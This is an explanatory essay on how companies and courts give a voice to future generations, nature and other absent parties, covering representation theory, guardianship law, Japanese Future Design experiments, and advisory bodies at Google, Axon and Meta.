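# Who speaks for absent and unborn people in corporate governance

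## What it means to represent someone who cannot speak

Proxy representation in corporate governance means assigning a person or body, called a proxy, to speak or decide in a company's affairs for a party that cannot do so itself. These absent parties are usually future generations, the natural world and humanity as a whole. Company decisions affect all of them, but none of them can appoint, instruct or dismiss anyone.

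A handful of firms have given nature a seat on the board. Others have set up outside councils to advise them, or have placed voting shares with a trust. Two developers of advanced AI have given another body a say over who sits on their boards, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Governments have been doing this for longer. Michael Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies, the earliest from the 1990s, whose job is to bring the interests of future people into political decisions. The legal problem is much older. Civil law has long had a category of "the absent", people who have left home and cannot be traced. As Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati (2023) point out in *Representing the Absent*, such a person may still have a family, a business and property, and somebody has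 to be able to act for them in the meantime.

### Authorisation, accountability and acting for others

Most modern discussion of representation starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She defines representation as making present, in some sense, what is not literally present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts her account into four views. The formal view covers authorisation, the act that gives a representative the right to speak for someone, and accountability, which means that person can demand reasons from the representative and punish or remove them. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people represented, and on the symbolic view, the representative stands for them as an emblem. On the substantive view, a representative acts for others, in their interest.

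The formal tests establish whether a person holds an office legitimately and whether anyone can sanction them, but provide no standard for judging how well they do the job. A self-appointed campaigner may serve a group admirably even when a properly elected member of parliament is useless to it.

When constituents are alive, authorisation, accountability and acting in their interest tend to go together. Voters authorise a member at one election and can punish her at the next, so she has a motive to act in their interest. Someone born in 2150 can neither authorise nor punish a representative today. Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, argues that because legislators answer only to present citizens, they have good reason not to stray far from what those citizens want in the short term. Company directors who answer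 only to present shareholders are in much the same position. Danielle Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, adds that constituents ordinarily tell their representative what they want, which the unborn also cannot do.

There is an old argument about whether representatives should be delegates, who follow the expressed wishes of the people who sent them, or trustees, who follow their own judgement of what is best for those people. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who gave the trustee view its classic statement, told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his industry. The unborn cannot give instructions, so nobody can be their delegate. Zwarthoed therefore concludes that anyone who represents them must be a trustee.

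Pitkin did not think trusteeship could be separated from the people represented. A representative may act independently, she argued, but "the principal's wishes must be potentially there and potentially relevant". Burke's electors could and did complain, whereas future people will have wishes only after the decision, when it is too late for complaints to change anything. Only the substantive part of her account, acting in someone's interest, still applies to them. This fits Burke's view of interests, which on Pitkin's reading were objective and unattached to particular people. It also makes representation depend heavily on the proxy's character.

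Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, offers a useful way to think about that weight by distinguishing two models of representation. In the sanctions model, representatives' interests conflict with those of the people they represent, who must therefore monitor and punish them. In the selection model, the represented put their effort into finding someone who already wants what they want, and afterwards mainly ask for explanations. People largely choose judges and nannies this way. Zwarthoed applies the selection model to future generations, arguing that their inability to remove the proxy matters less if the proxy's motives are right from the start. But someone living still has to select the proxy, and in a company that may be the management the proxy is supposed to restrain.

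### Guardians and trustees in the law

Courts have long dealt with unborn people without first settling on a theory of how to represent them. Their main device is the guardian *ad litem*, a person a judge appoints to protect someone's interests in one case.

*Hatch v. Riggs National Bank*, a 1966 decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, shows how someone can be appointed to consent for people not yet born. In 1923 Anna Hatch had put property into a trust that she could not revoke. It paid her the income for life, and on her death the capital would go to whomever she named in her will or, failing that, to her next of kin. Decades later she wanted an extra $5,000 a year out of the capital. She could change the trust only if every beneficiary agreed, and some of the possible heirs did not yet exist. The court rejected her argument that she was the only real beneficiary.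 But it said the lower court could appoint a guardian *ad litem* to consent for the unborn if her two sisters, who were her heirs at the time, agreed to the change and there was a reasonable possibility that it protected everyone else who might inherit. The judges reasoned that the unborn heirs, though not identifiable as individuals, were identifiable as a class and had a recognisable interest.

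The guardian in such a case can bargain. Hatch could have cut her heirs out by will at any time, so a guardian might sensibly have given up some capital in return for a share that she could no longer take away. Statutes in several states provide for similar appointments. The Iowa Code's *Appointment of guardian ad litem* (2017) lets a court appoint a guardian for an unborn person when representation would otherwise be inadequate, and requires the court to put its reasons on the record. The same section lets the guardian consider "general family benefit" when approving a settlement, so the person who is supposed to speak for the unborn may also weigh the convenience of living relatives.

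Representing an unborn heir works partly because the guardian's task is narrow. The heir's interest is in a sum of money, a document defines that interest, and a judge supervises the guardian until the case ends.

A trustee's job lasts longer. A trustee holds property for the benefit of others, must manage it loyally and carefully, and answers to the beneficiaries in court if he does not. Beneficiaries can include people not yet born. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, only an aim. English law traditionally refused to uphold most purpose trusts because no one could enforce them. Charitable trusts were the exception, since the attorney general could enforce them. Delaware and several other American states now also allow non-charitable purpose trusts, and the founder normally names someone to enforce the purpose.

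Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, extended the idea of guardianship beyond human beings. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), he proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He argued that streams' inability to speak was no reason to deny them rights, because corporations, infants and universities cannot speak either, and lawyers speak for them. Under his scheme, a friend of an endangered natural object, such as an environmental group, would apply to a court to become its guardian. The guardian could inspect the land, monitor pollution, appear at hearings on matters such as water standards, and sue in the object's name. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest.

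Stone wanted the river itself represented in court partly because the landowners' losses can be smaller than the damage to the river. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a river each year, but the landowners downstream lose only $3,000 between them. If stopping the pollution would cost the factory more than $3,000, it can pay the landowners and carry on. Even if the landowners win an order to stop the pollution, they can agree not to enforce it for any price above $3,000 that the factory is willing to pay. Either way, nobody counts the other $7,000 of damage. The same problem arises for people who do not exist yet, because when only present parties can sue, they can settle without counting the harm to future people.

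Stone acknowledged the weak point of his guardianship idea only in a footnote. Guardians are especially hard to oversee when no identifiable human beneficiaries have a selfish reason to watch them. He suggested borrowing from charity law and putting guardians under the attorney general's supervision. He later retreated from full legal rights to a weaker notion he called "considerateness". Gary Varner (1987), in *Do Species Have Standing?*, thought this retreat both unnecessary and undesirable.

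### Whether anyone can represent the unborn

A guardian may protect someone without representing them, and philosophers disagree about whether representing future people is possible at all. Two reasons for attempting it underlie the dispute. The first is justice, since present decisions may harm future people and a proxy might reduce that harm. The second is democratic legitimacy, based on the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Zwarthoed shows that the choice between these aims matters in practice. An advisory commission is enough for justice if it actually secures fair treatment, but legitimacy gives future people a claim to a share of power, which an advisory commission does not provide.

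In 1996, Andrew Dobson made one of the first detailed proposals, which was to reserve some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. The environmental movement would supply both the candidates and the voters for these seats, acting as a "proxy electorate". Future people cannot vote out a bad representative, so Dobson's ingenious solution is to give that power to living people who presumably care about them.

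Ekeli has several objections to this. Environmentalists would get two votes where everyone else has one, although Dobson was willing to have them give up the ordinary vote. They are not the only people who care about posterity, and they have no special insight into pensions or public debt, which also affect later generations. And a small block of seats, which Ekeli supposes to be 5 or 10 per cent, could not stop a short-sighted majority. Ekeli had earlier proposed giving all citizens a second vote for such representatives, but his later scheme drops them. Instead, any third of the ordinary legislators could delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it, if they made a plausible initial case that it would seriously harm posterity. A constitutional court would settle disputes and reject tactical abuses. Companies could also use a procedural check of this kind instead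 of appointing special representatives.

According to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey's *Enfranchising the future* (2019), Anja Karnein worries that people who claim to speak for future generations may simply be advancing their own agenda, because no one exists who could contradict them. She still defends a form of surrogate representation, in which would-be representatives must show, by their personal characteristics or the positions they take, that they are suited to the role.

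Another problem is that nobody can know what people in two centuries will want. The standard reply is that a proxy does not need to know their wishes, because their basic interests are already known. Whatever else they value, they will need breathable air, clean water and adequate food. Other writers add human rights or an interest in autonomy. Karnein finds autonomy an awkward addition, because respecting a person's autonomy usually means deferring to their preferences, and a proxy can only substitute its own judgement for those preferences.

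The reply seems right but limited. It gives a proxy good reason to oppose a decision that might poison an aquifer or, at the extreme, kill a large part of humanity. It helps much less when the choice is between faster growth and a better-preserved landscape, or when a policy benefits people born in 2080 but harms those born in 2180. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey stress that future generations are not one group with one interest. A mandate to prevent grave and irreversible harm is therefore easier to defend than a general mandate to say what future people would prefer.

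In *Representing the Future*, André Santos Campos (2020) argues that the idea of representing future people is confused. In his view, representation brings people into politics as equals and gives them a voice of their own. Because future people do not yet exist, their supposed representative creates both the constituency and its opinions, and could include anything. Trustees and guardians stand above those they protect, so he does not count them as representatives. He would have legislatures take proper account of children, whose long-term interests overlap with those of people born later. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Ludvig Beckman (2023) accepts that proxies might bring future people into particular decisions, but argues that proxies could not give them the power to make or amend the constitution under which those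 decisions are made. He concludes that justice is the better guide.

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld holds that a representative is whoever the relevant audience recognises as one. The Supreme Court of the Philippines gave such recognition in 1993, when it allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of "succeeding generations" as well as themselves. Recognition is clearly enough to give someone the role, but it does not show that they deserve it, and Karnein, among others, argues that the audience cannot use just any rule it likes to decide whom to recognise. The disagreement continues. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in the *Conclusion* to a book on the subject, defend proxies as a practical way of involving future generations in climate policy.

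For a company, the dispute over the word "representation" probably matters less than an objection about motive. If living people do not care about the future, they will appoint proxies who do not care either, and if they do care, they hardly need proxies. Zwarthoed answers that having a proxy in the room can change how people see an issue. Founders who care now may also need a proxy because they expect to care less, or to have less control, once they have taken large sums from investors. A proxy with secure powers can bind the company to their original intention, though whether the binding holds depends on company law.

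### Who decides in a company, and for whom

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and can generally remove them, though the rules vary. Directors are therefore both authorised by and accountable to the people who put up the money. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A company can alter this arrangement in its charter by creating different classes of shares. A special share may carry the right to choose certain directors or to veto a sale, with little or no claim on profits.

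Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another's benefit or for a stated purpose. In Delaware, where a majority of large American companies are incorporated, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. They may spend company money on the environment or on workers if they can tie this to the long-run value of the business, and courts seldom second-guess directors who were informed and had no personal stake in the decision. Under British law, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders while considering employees, the environment and the long term.

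Under company law, a director whom a particular group puts on the board owes loyalty to the company as a whole and is not that group's delegate. This applies to stakeholder directors, who sit on the board on behalf of a group other than shareholders. Burke took a similar view of Parliament when he told Bristol's voters that a member, once chosen, was a member of Parliament and no longer of Bristol.

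When directors breach their duties, the injured party is normally the company, which those same directors control. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name and any damages go to the company. Stone used this device to explain his argument for giving rivers legal rights. Without such suits, shareholders could recover only their own losses, and the damage to the company itself might never be counted. Employees, neighbours and future people have no equivalent right to sue.

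The public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes directors' duties but barely changes who can sue to enforce them. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. This requirement protects directors who turn down profit for the mission but doesn't compel them to do so, because courts will accept almost any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to help.

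A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its board often chooses its own successors, and if a charity's board misuses the assets, the state attorney general can step in. When a nonprofit or a purpose trust holds voting shares in a business, someone other than an investor holds the position to which company law gives the most power.

### Four kinds of proxy and six questions

Proxies in companies take four main forms. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi's distinction between attending, having a voice and having a vote helps to tell them apart.

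An adviser can only give advice, and the company is free to ignore it or not to ask for it. Rose found this weakness common among the public bodies he studied, which could usually state the interests of future generations but often had no means of responding when governments ignored them.

A director has a vote, access to board papers and a place in the discussion. Ekeli's objection to Dobson's reserved seats also applies to a body as small as a board, since one director in ten will lose any vote that the other nine care about. He grants, however, that numbers matter less during deliberation, because a single member can raise facts and proposals that nobody else would have.

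A guardian with standing, meaning the right to bring a matter before a court, needs a judge rather than a majority, and a legal right for the judge to apply. The guardian *ad litem* and Stone's guardian of the river are both examples.

The holder of controlling votes can choose directors or block changes to the charter. This is formally the strongest position, but it can be hard to use against a particular decision, because replacing a board takes time and often happens after the decision that provoked it.

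The same form can be powerful in one company and ornamental in another. Six questions bring out the difference.

1. Who appoints the proxy? Where no absent party can punish a bad choice, nearly everything depends on the people who make it.
2. Who can remove it, and on what grounds? A proxy whom the chief executive can dismiss at will has a reason to be agreeable.
3. Who pays? Control of a budget is a form of discipline even when nobody ever threatens to use it.
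4. What is the proxy told? Stone wanted his guardians to have a right of inspection, since they could hardly object to damage they had not heard about.
5. What can it block? Between advice and a full veto there are intermediate powers, such as a right to delay a decision or to require a written answer.
6. Who can enforce its mandate if the company disregards it, or if the proxy itself stops trying? For a charity this is the attorney general, for a purpose trust usually a person named in the trust document, and for a PBC a sufficiently large shareholder. For an advisory council it is as a rule nobody.

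## Experiments in which one person speaks for future people

Researchers in Japan have tested something close to Ekeli's suggestion that a lone representative can influence a discussion without having the votes to win it. They belong to a movement called Future Design. Nakagawa (2024), in *Praxis of Future Design*, traces it to the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who was at Osaka University in 2012. Its main device is the "imaginary future generation", one or more living people whom the organisers ask to argue on behalf of people not yet born, or as if they were those people. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, credit the idea to the Iroquois Confederacy's Great Law of Peace, which they say requires every deliberation to consider the seventh generation from now.

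### The dilemma game

The basic test is the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game. Three people in a room form one "generation". They must agree on option A or option B and then divide the money among themselves. In the original version, the first group gets 3,600 yen for A and 2,700 yen for B. If it chooses A, both amounts fall by 900 yen for the next group, which must choose between 2,700 and 1,800. If it chooses B, the next group has the same options as the first. The same rule applies to every later group.

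| Group | Yen if every group takes A | Yen if every group takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 2,700 |
| Fifth | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

A group that chooses A gains 900 yen, and every later group loses 900. Later groups cannot repay or punish earlier ones, so people who care only about their own money will choose A whatever they expect others to do. The game differs in this way from most experiments on cooperation, in which being generous can benefit a player because the other side may return the generosity.

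### The Kochi experiment

For *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues ran the game in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. Their results cover 180 students in 12 chains of five groups. In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card that made them the representative of later groups, while the other five chains had no representatives. The instructions told representatives to negotiate for the later groups and not for themselves. Their pay still came out of their own group's earnings, so they lost money if they succeeded. Each group had ten minutes to decide and could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The instructions never mentioned generations or sustainability, and the players did not know how many groups would follow.

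Without a representative, 7 of 25 groups (28 per cent) chose B. With one, 21 of 35 (60 per cent) did.

Recordings of the discussions show that this happened mostly because the representatives persuaded people. Among the other two members of their groups, 54 per cent ended up favouring B, compared with 28 per cent of the students in groups without a representative. Groups with a representative also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average against three and a half. Timilsina and colleagues re-examined the recordings and found that a representative brought a wider range of ideas into the discussion, but so did a "neutral icebreaker", an ordinary member who got the conversation going without taking sides. Part of the effect may therefore come simply from having a proper discussion.

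The representatives were not especially dependable. Of the 33 whose final opinion was clear, 10 favoured A. The researchers could establish everyone's position in 32 of the groups with a representative, and in 9 of those nobody favoured B by the end.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks from the headline percentages. The 60 decisions came from only 12 chains, and they were not independent because each group saw what its predecessors had done. A rank test on the chain totals gives a p-value of about 0.05, at the conventional threshold. In the first four groups of each chain, 19 of 28 groups with a representative chose B, compared with only 4 of 20 without one. In the fifth group the difference reversed, to 2 of 7 with a representative and 3 of 5 without, though with so few groups this may be chance. Kamijo and colleagues worried instead that Japanese students taking instructions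 from professors might have done what they thought the professors wanted.

### Dhaka and later tests

In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran the game in Bangladesh. Their players in Dhaka, the capital, ranged from managers to slum residents, and the representative was called the "minister of future". Their 2023 paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, reports that the role had no effect in Dhaka, where 31 per cent of groups chose B without a minister and 29 per cent chose it with one.

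The researchers' explanation is that the players in Dhaka and Kochi were different kinds of people. In a separate exercise, players divided points between themselves and a stranger, and the researchers used these choices to classify them as "prosocial" or "proself". About three-quarters of the Dhaka players were proself, and roughly half the groups there had no prosocial member. In Kochi, every group with a representative had at least one prosocial member.

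This complicates a finding from Kochi. Kamijo and colleagues had concluded that a representative helps most where there are fewer prosocial people. Among their groups with at least one proself member, all nine without a representative chose A, while 13 of the 21 with one chose B. In Dhaka, only 4 per cent of groups with a minister but no prosocial members chose B. Among groups with exactly one prosocial member, half of those with a minister chose B, against 14 per cent of those without a minister, though the numbers are small. Most likely, a representative needs at least one person in the group who is open to persuasion. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations*, note in their review of the field that the role did make a difference among rural Bangladeshis.

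The researchers then changed the design in Dhaka so that it no longer relied on one person. All three members first imagined themselves as the next group and agreed on what they would ask the present group to do. They then returned to their real position and chose. If the two answers differed, they took an anonymous majority vote. Under this "future ahead and back" procedure, 81 per cent of groups chose B. The comparison with the other sessions is imperfect because these took place more than a year later and added a secret ballot. The procedure also pressures people to be consistent, as its designers intended. The gain was much smaller in a one-person version of the game, described in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), and Kuo and colleagues put it at 15.8 per cent.

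*Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma* (Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues, 2019) proposes another remedy, recording each group's reasons for its choice so that later groups can read them. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025), a review of the field's first decade, reports that this raised the share of sustainable choices from 64 to 85 per cent in a field experiment in Nepal. Saijo co-authored nearly all the experiments described so far, so independent work matters more than usual here.

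Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Taiwan at the end of 2021 and had a randomly chosen half of them first answer five open questions about the lives of future generations. This made them 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax over the existing policy, which had none. However, no respondent had to pay the tax, and a review cites another study in which the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

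In two preregistered studies with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, people chose the sustainable option more often when they believed that future members of their own group would benefit, and acted more selfishly when outsiders would (*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, 2025). The second study used Japanese and Chinese nationality as the groups. Directors asked to consider "the future" may likewise think mainly of their own company's future staff and customers.

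### Yahaba and trials inside companies

In 2015 Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture in northern Japan, became the first municipality to use the method comprehensively. Residents formed four groups to plan the town's revitalisation, two as present inhabitants and two as people living in 2060. Each future group then negotiated joint proposals with a present group. Hara (2024), in *Future Design and Industrial Innovation*, reports that the future groups built more on the town's existing strengths, were more willing to take on complicated and slow problems, and were more eager for social change. Matsumoto, Kyoto and other places have since run their own exercises.

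Future people had a much stronger position in Yahaba than in the laboratory, because their representatives made up half the participants and prepared their own plan before negotiating. But unlike the students, the Yahaba participants didn't give up any money during the exercise. The results describe what residents proposed and how they ranked problems, so they don't show that the town made a sacrifice for its later inhabitants.

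The trials inside companies have the same limitation. Organo, a Japanese water engineering company, began one in 2019 with a research team from Osaka University. About 20 employees from research and corporate planning met six times in five groups to discuss research strategy, both as themselves and as people of 2050. As people of 2050, they produced more new ideas and gave less weight to customers' wants, differences from competitors and business models when judging a strategy. In a second round in 2021, the employees came to give environmental problems and social needs more weight when choosing research themes. Organo has kept the practice and also uses it to train staff.

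Teikoku-ion, a plating company, ran a similar exercise in 2020 and a further round the next year. A survey after that round found that some of the change in employees' outlook had lasted. In 2022, 11 employees of five large companies worked with 15 students on what society would need in 2050. None of the research directions they proposed from the future position matched those they had proposed from the present one, and 64 per cent of respondents to a follow-up survey said that new perspectives or ideas had emerged.

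Hara, who helped found Future Design, reads these results as evidence that it can shift innovation towards the long term. The results do suggest that employees think differently after the exercise. But no company in these trials turned down money it could otherwise have had. New research themes can be profitable, so a company gives up little by welcoming them.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

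None of this research put a representative of future people on a company board that then voted on a costly decision. Researchers at Lancaster University describe a related practice, "generational governance", in which people some 30 years younger than the average chief executive join the main board or form a board of their own. These younger members will live with more of the consequences of board decisions than their elders. Unlike unborn people, however, they can speak for themselves, and they may well have career ambitions in the company.

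The experiments involved small sums. Choosing B in Kochi cost each student about 300 yen, or roughly $2.50. In Dhaka it cost about 60 taka, which was less in dollars but around a ninth of an average household's daily income. Neither experiment varied this cost, so there is no evidence on how quickly a representative's influence weakens as the sacrifice grows. A company that holds back a product may give up hundreds of millions of dollars, and directors who own shares bear part of that loss.

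Directors mostly decide about other people's money, which could make them more generous than students dividing their own. But those people can usually replace the directors, whereas nobody had power over the students once they left the room. Directors' duty of loyalty also stops them from simply following the Kochi instruction to negotiate for someone else.

Directors also have careers to protect, unlike the Kochi representatives, who got their role by drawing a card and could not be dismissed from it or promoted for being agreeable. Even so, three in ten representatives finished on the other side, and a director who could lose a seat may give way more readily. However, *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* (2023) reports that people think well of those who help future generations, even when it disadvantages others today. That may protect a director's public standing,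 but it probably matters less to colleagues whose bonuses depend on the vote.

Repeated meetings could make a representative more or less influential. The students had only a few minutes together, so a representative could annoy the others without consequences. A director who raises the same objection every month may find that colleagues stop listening, or may gradually earn their trust and learn which arguments persuade them. The experiments cannot show which is more likely, because each group made only one decision.

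The size of the group matters more clearly. The Kochi representatives succeeded by winning converts, and the number of members who favoured A had a correlation of 0.95 with the group's choice. A lone representative needs one convert for a majority in a group of three, but five on a board of ten. Kamijo and colleagues expected the effect to depend strongly on the share of representatives in the group, but their experiment did not test other group sizes.

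The game also removes the dispute over how much a decision will harm later people, which would take up most of a real board's time. Every player knew exactly what A would cost the next group. In a company, the harm is usually a forecast, managers hold much of the evidence for it, and a director who wants to go ahead can doubt the forecast without admitting to selfishness. The experiments therefore test whether people will make a sacrifice once they accept that their choice would harm someone later. They provide little evidence about whether a representative could get a board to accept that.

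The two procedures that did best in South Asia would be easy for a board to copy. Before voting, directors could work out what their successors would ask of them. They could also record their reasons for those successors to read. Neither procedure relies on a lone proxy to hold out against everyone else. However, they don't give anyone the power to stop a decision, and a board that adopts them voluntarily can also choose to drop them.

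## Advisory councils without a vote: Google, Axon and Meta

Members of a company's advisory council have to persuade executives who then decide without them, whereas the representatives in the Kochi experiment had to persuade two other students but took part in the decision. Google, Axon and Meta have set up such councils to advise on contentious technology or policy. Meta's Oversight Board can also overrule the company on individual posts.

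### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who would meet four times that year. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) presented it as a supplement to the company's internal procedures for applying its 2018 AI principles, a set of ethical commitments. The members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former deputy secretary of state and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

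Google chose all eight members without publishing its criteria. One of them, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, later asked her contacts at the company why it had picked her. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recounts that Google wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things its staff did not, and who would be blunt but willing to listen. It did not intend any of them to represent a particular class of people.

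Complaints about James began at once, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Critics objected to her positions on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. Four days after the announcement the privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google employees then petitioned for James's removal. In their letter of 1 April, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they argued that representatives of vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about AI. Nearly 2,500 employees signed. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had not yet met.

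Bryson thought this was a real loss. The members had been due to spend a day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Critics had attacked the council on behalf of disadvantaged groups, but she believed those groups would be less safe without it. She also confirmed that Google never meant the council to have executive control. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, a dozen outside experts explained what had gone wrong, and several of their objections would have applied even if James had not been a member. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of product development. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, wanted the council to have the authority to refuse projects.

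Google's employees had more influence over the company than the council would have had, because Google depends on its engineers and could do without outside advisers. Walker promised that Google would find "different ways of getting outside opinions". In February 2025, nearly six years after the council ended, Google removed a pledge from the AI principles that the council was supposed to help apply. The pledge had ruled out developing AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

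### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, based in Arizona, makes the Taser and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. It founded its AI ethics board in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's membership and funding in unusual detail. Axon picked the initial members, with some consultation. Those members suggested later ones, whom the existing board ratified. Each member could receive up to $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 retainer and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 towards staff support from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University whose director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

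In return for advice, Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. Members signed confidentiality agreements that covered products in development but let them speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. They reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused them information, though getting it in time was harder. Company presentations had taken up much of the early meetings, and in one case members learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it.

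The board's best-known success came in 2019, when it advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was unreliable in real conditions and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. Axon agreed. It probably gave up little in the short term, since it had told the board that none of its staff were working on a product that matched faces to a database.

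The Taser drone was a harder test because Axon wanted to build it. In 2021 the company told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. In *Axon's Project ION*, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) describe how the board then deliberated for more than a year. The members considered only a limited pilot, in which police would use the device instead of a gun if it would be dangerous for an officer to approach an armed person. They first designed safeguards that required a human to make every decision to fire, a supervisor to confirm it, and local legislators to authorise the programme. Then they voted on whether a pilot with all of these safeguards should go ahead.

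In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against the proposed pilot. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary greatly in quality, and officers who break the rules seldom pay damages themselves. Even if Axon chose careful agencies for the pilot, it might later sell to less careful ones.

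On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would develop the drone after all and promote it as an answer to school shootings. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman repeatedly urged Axon to hold back, but Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, announced the plan on 2 June. Axon disclosed the board's opposition about 1,200 words into its press release. The board had never assessed drones in schools, and it had not yet explained to the company its vote on the much narrower pilot.

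Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They acknowledged in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always been "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time Axon had also broken its promise to consult them. The company paused work on the drone, and the board disbanded shortly afterwards.

Smith still wanted armed drones after the pause. By January 2023, according to Friedman and colleagues, he was talking to teachers and policymakers to win acceptance for them. Later that year Axon bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon's new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, set up in 2022, reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to the company's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* page.

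Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 it began a trial with about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, whose cameras could detect some 7,000 people on police watch lists. In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. In 2019, the board had given unequal accuracy as a reason to wait. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, but by then he was an outsider with no special right to see them.

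### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is much better protected than the councils at Google and Axon. Meta, then called Facebook, created it to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and it began taking cases in October 2020. The company chose four co-chairs and worked with them to select the rest of the first 20 members. Since then, a board committee has proposed new members and the trustees of a separate trust have appointed them, for up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Meta appointed the trustees, so its influence over membership is now indirect.

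Most cases come from users who have exhausted Meta's appeals process, although Meta can also refer cases. The board accepts only a tiny fraction of users' appeals. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, puts questions to Meta and drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole board must approve. Meta must then restore or remove the post unless doing so could break the law. Meta decides whether it is practical to treat identical posts the same way. The board can attach policy recommendations to its decision. Meta must answer these publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

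In its most famous case, the board used its binding power to make Facebook reconsider the terms of Donald Trump's suspension. Facebook had suspended him indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the decision to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, because its rules contained no such penalty. The board gave the company six months to reconsider, and Facebook set the term at two years. However, Facebook declined to answer some of the board's questions, including one about how its design choices might have amplified Trump's posts, and the board had no way to compel it to hand over evidence.

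Its money comes from Meta through the trust, with $130 million in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board, these contributions are irrevocable and can only fund its own operation. Meta therefore cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking money back, though it can decline to give more. In 2024 it pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In 2026 it cut the board's funding and reportedly planned further cuts, then added $13 million in May to keep the board going through 2028, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. The TechYes article adds that the new money does not necessarily change plans to end funding after that. The $13 million is less than half of one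 year's funding at the 2024 rate.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its moderation rules since the board began work. It would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and limited automated enforcement mainly to the most serious violations. Meta could have asked the board for a formal advisory opinion beforehand, as it had on other policies, but did not.

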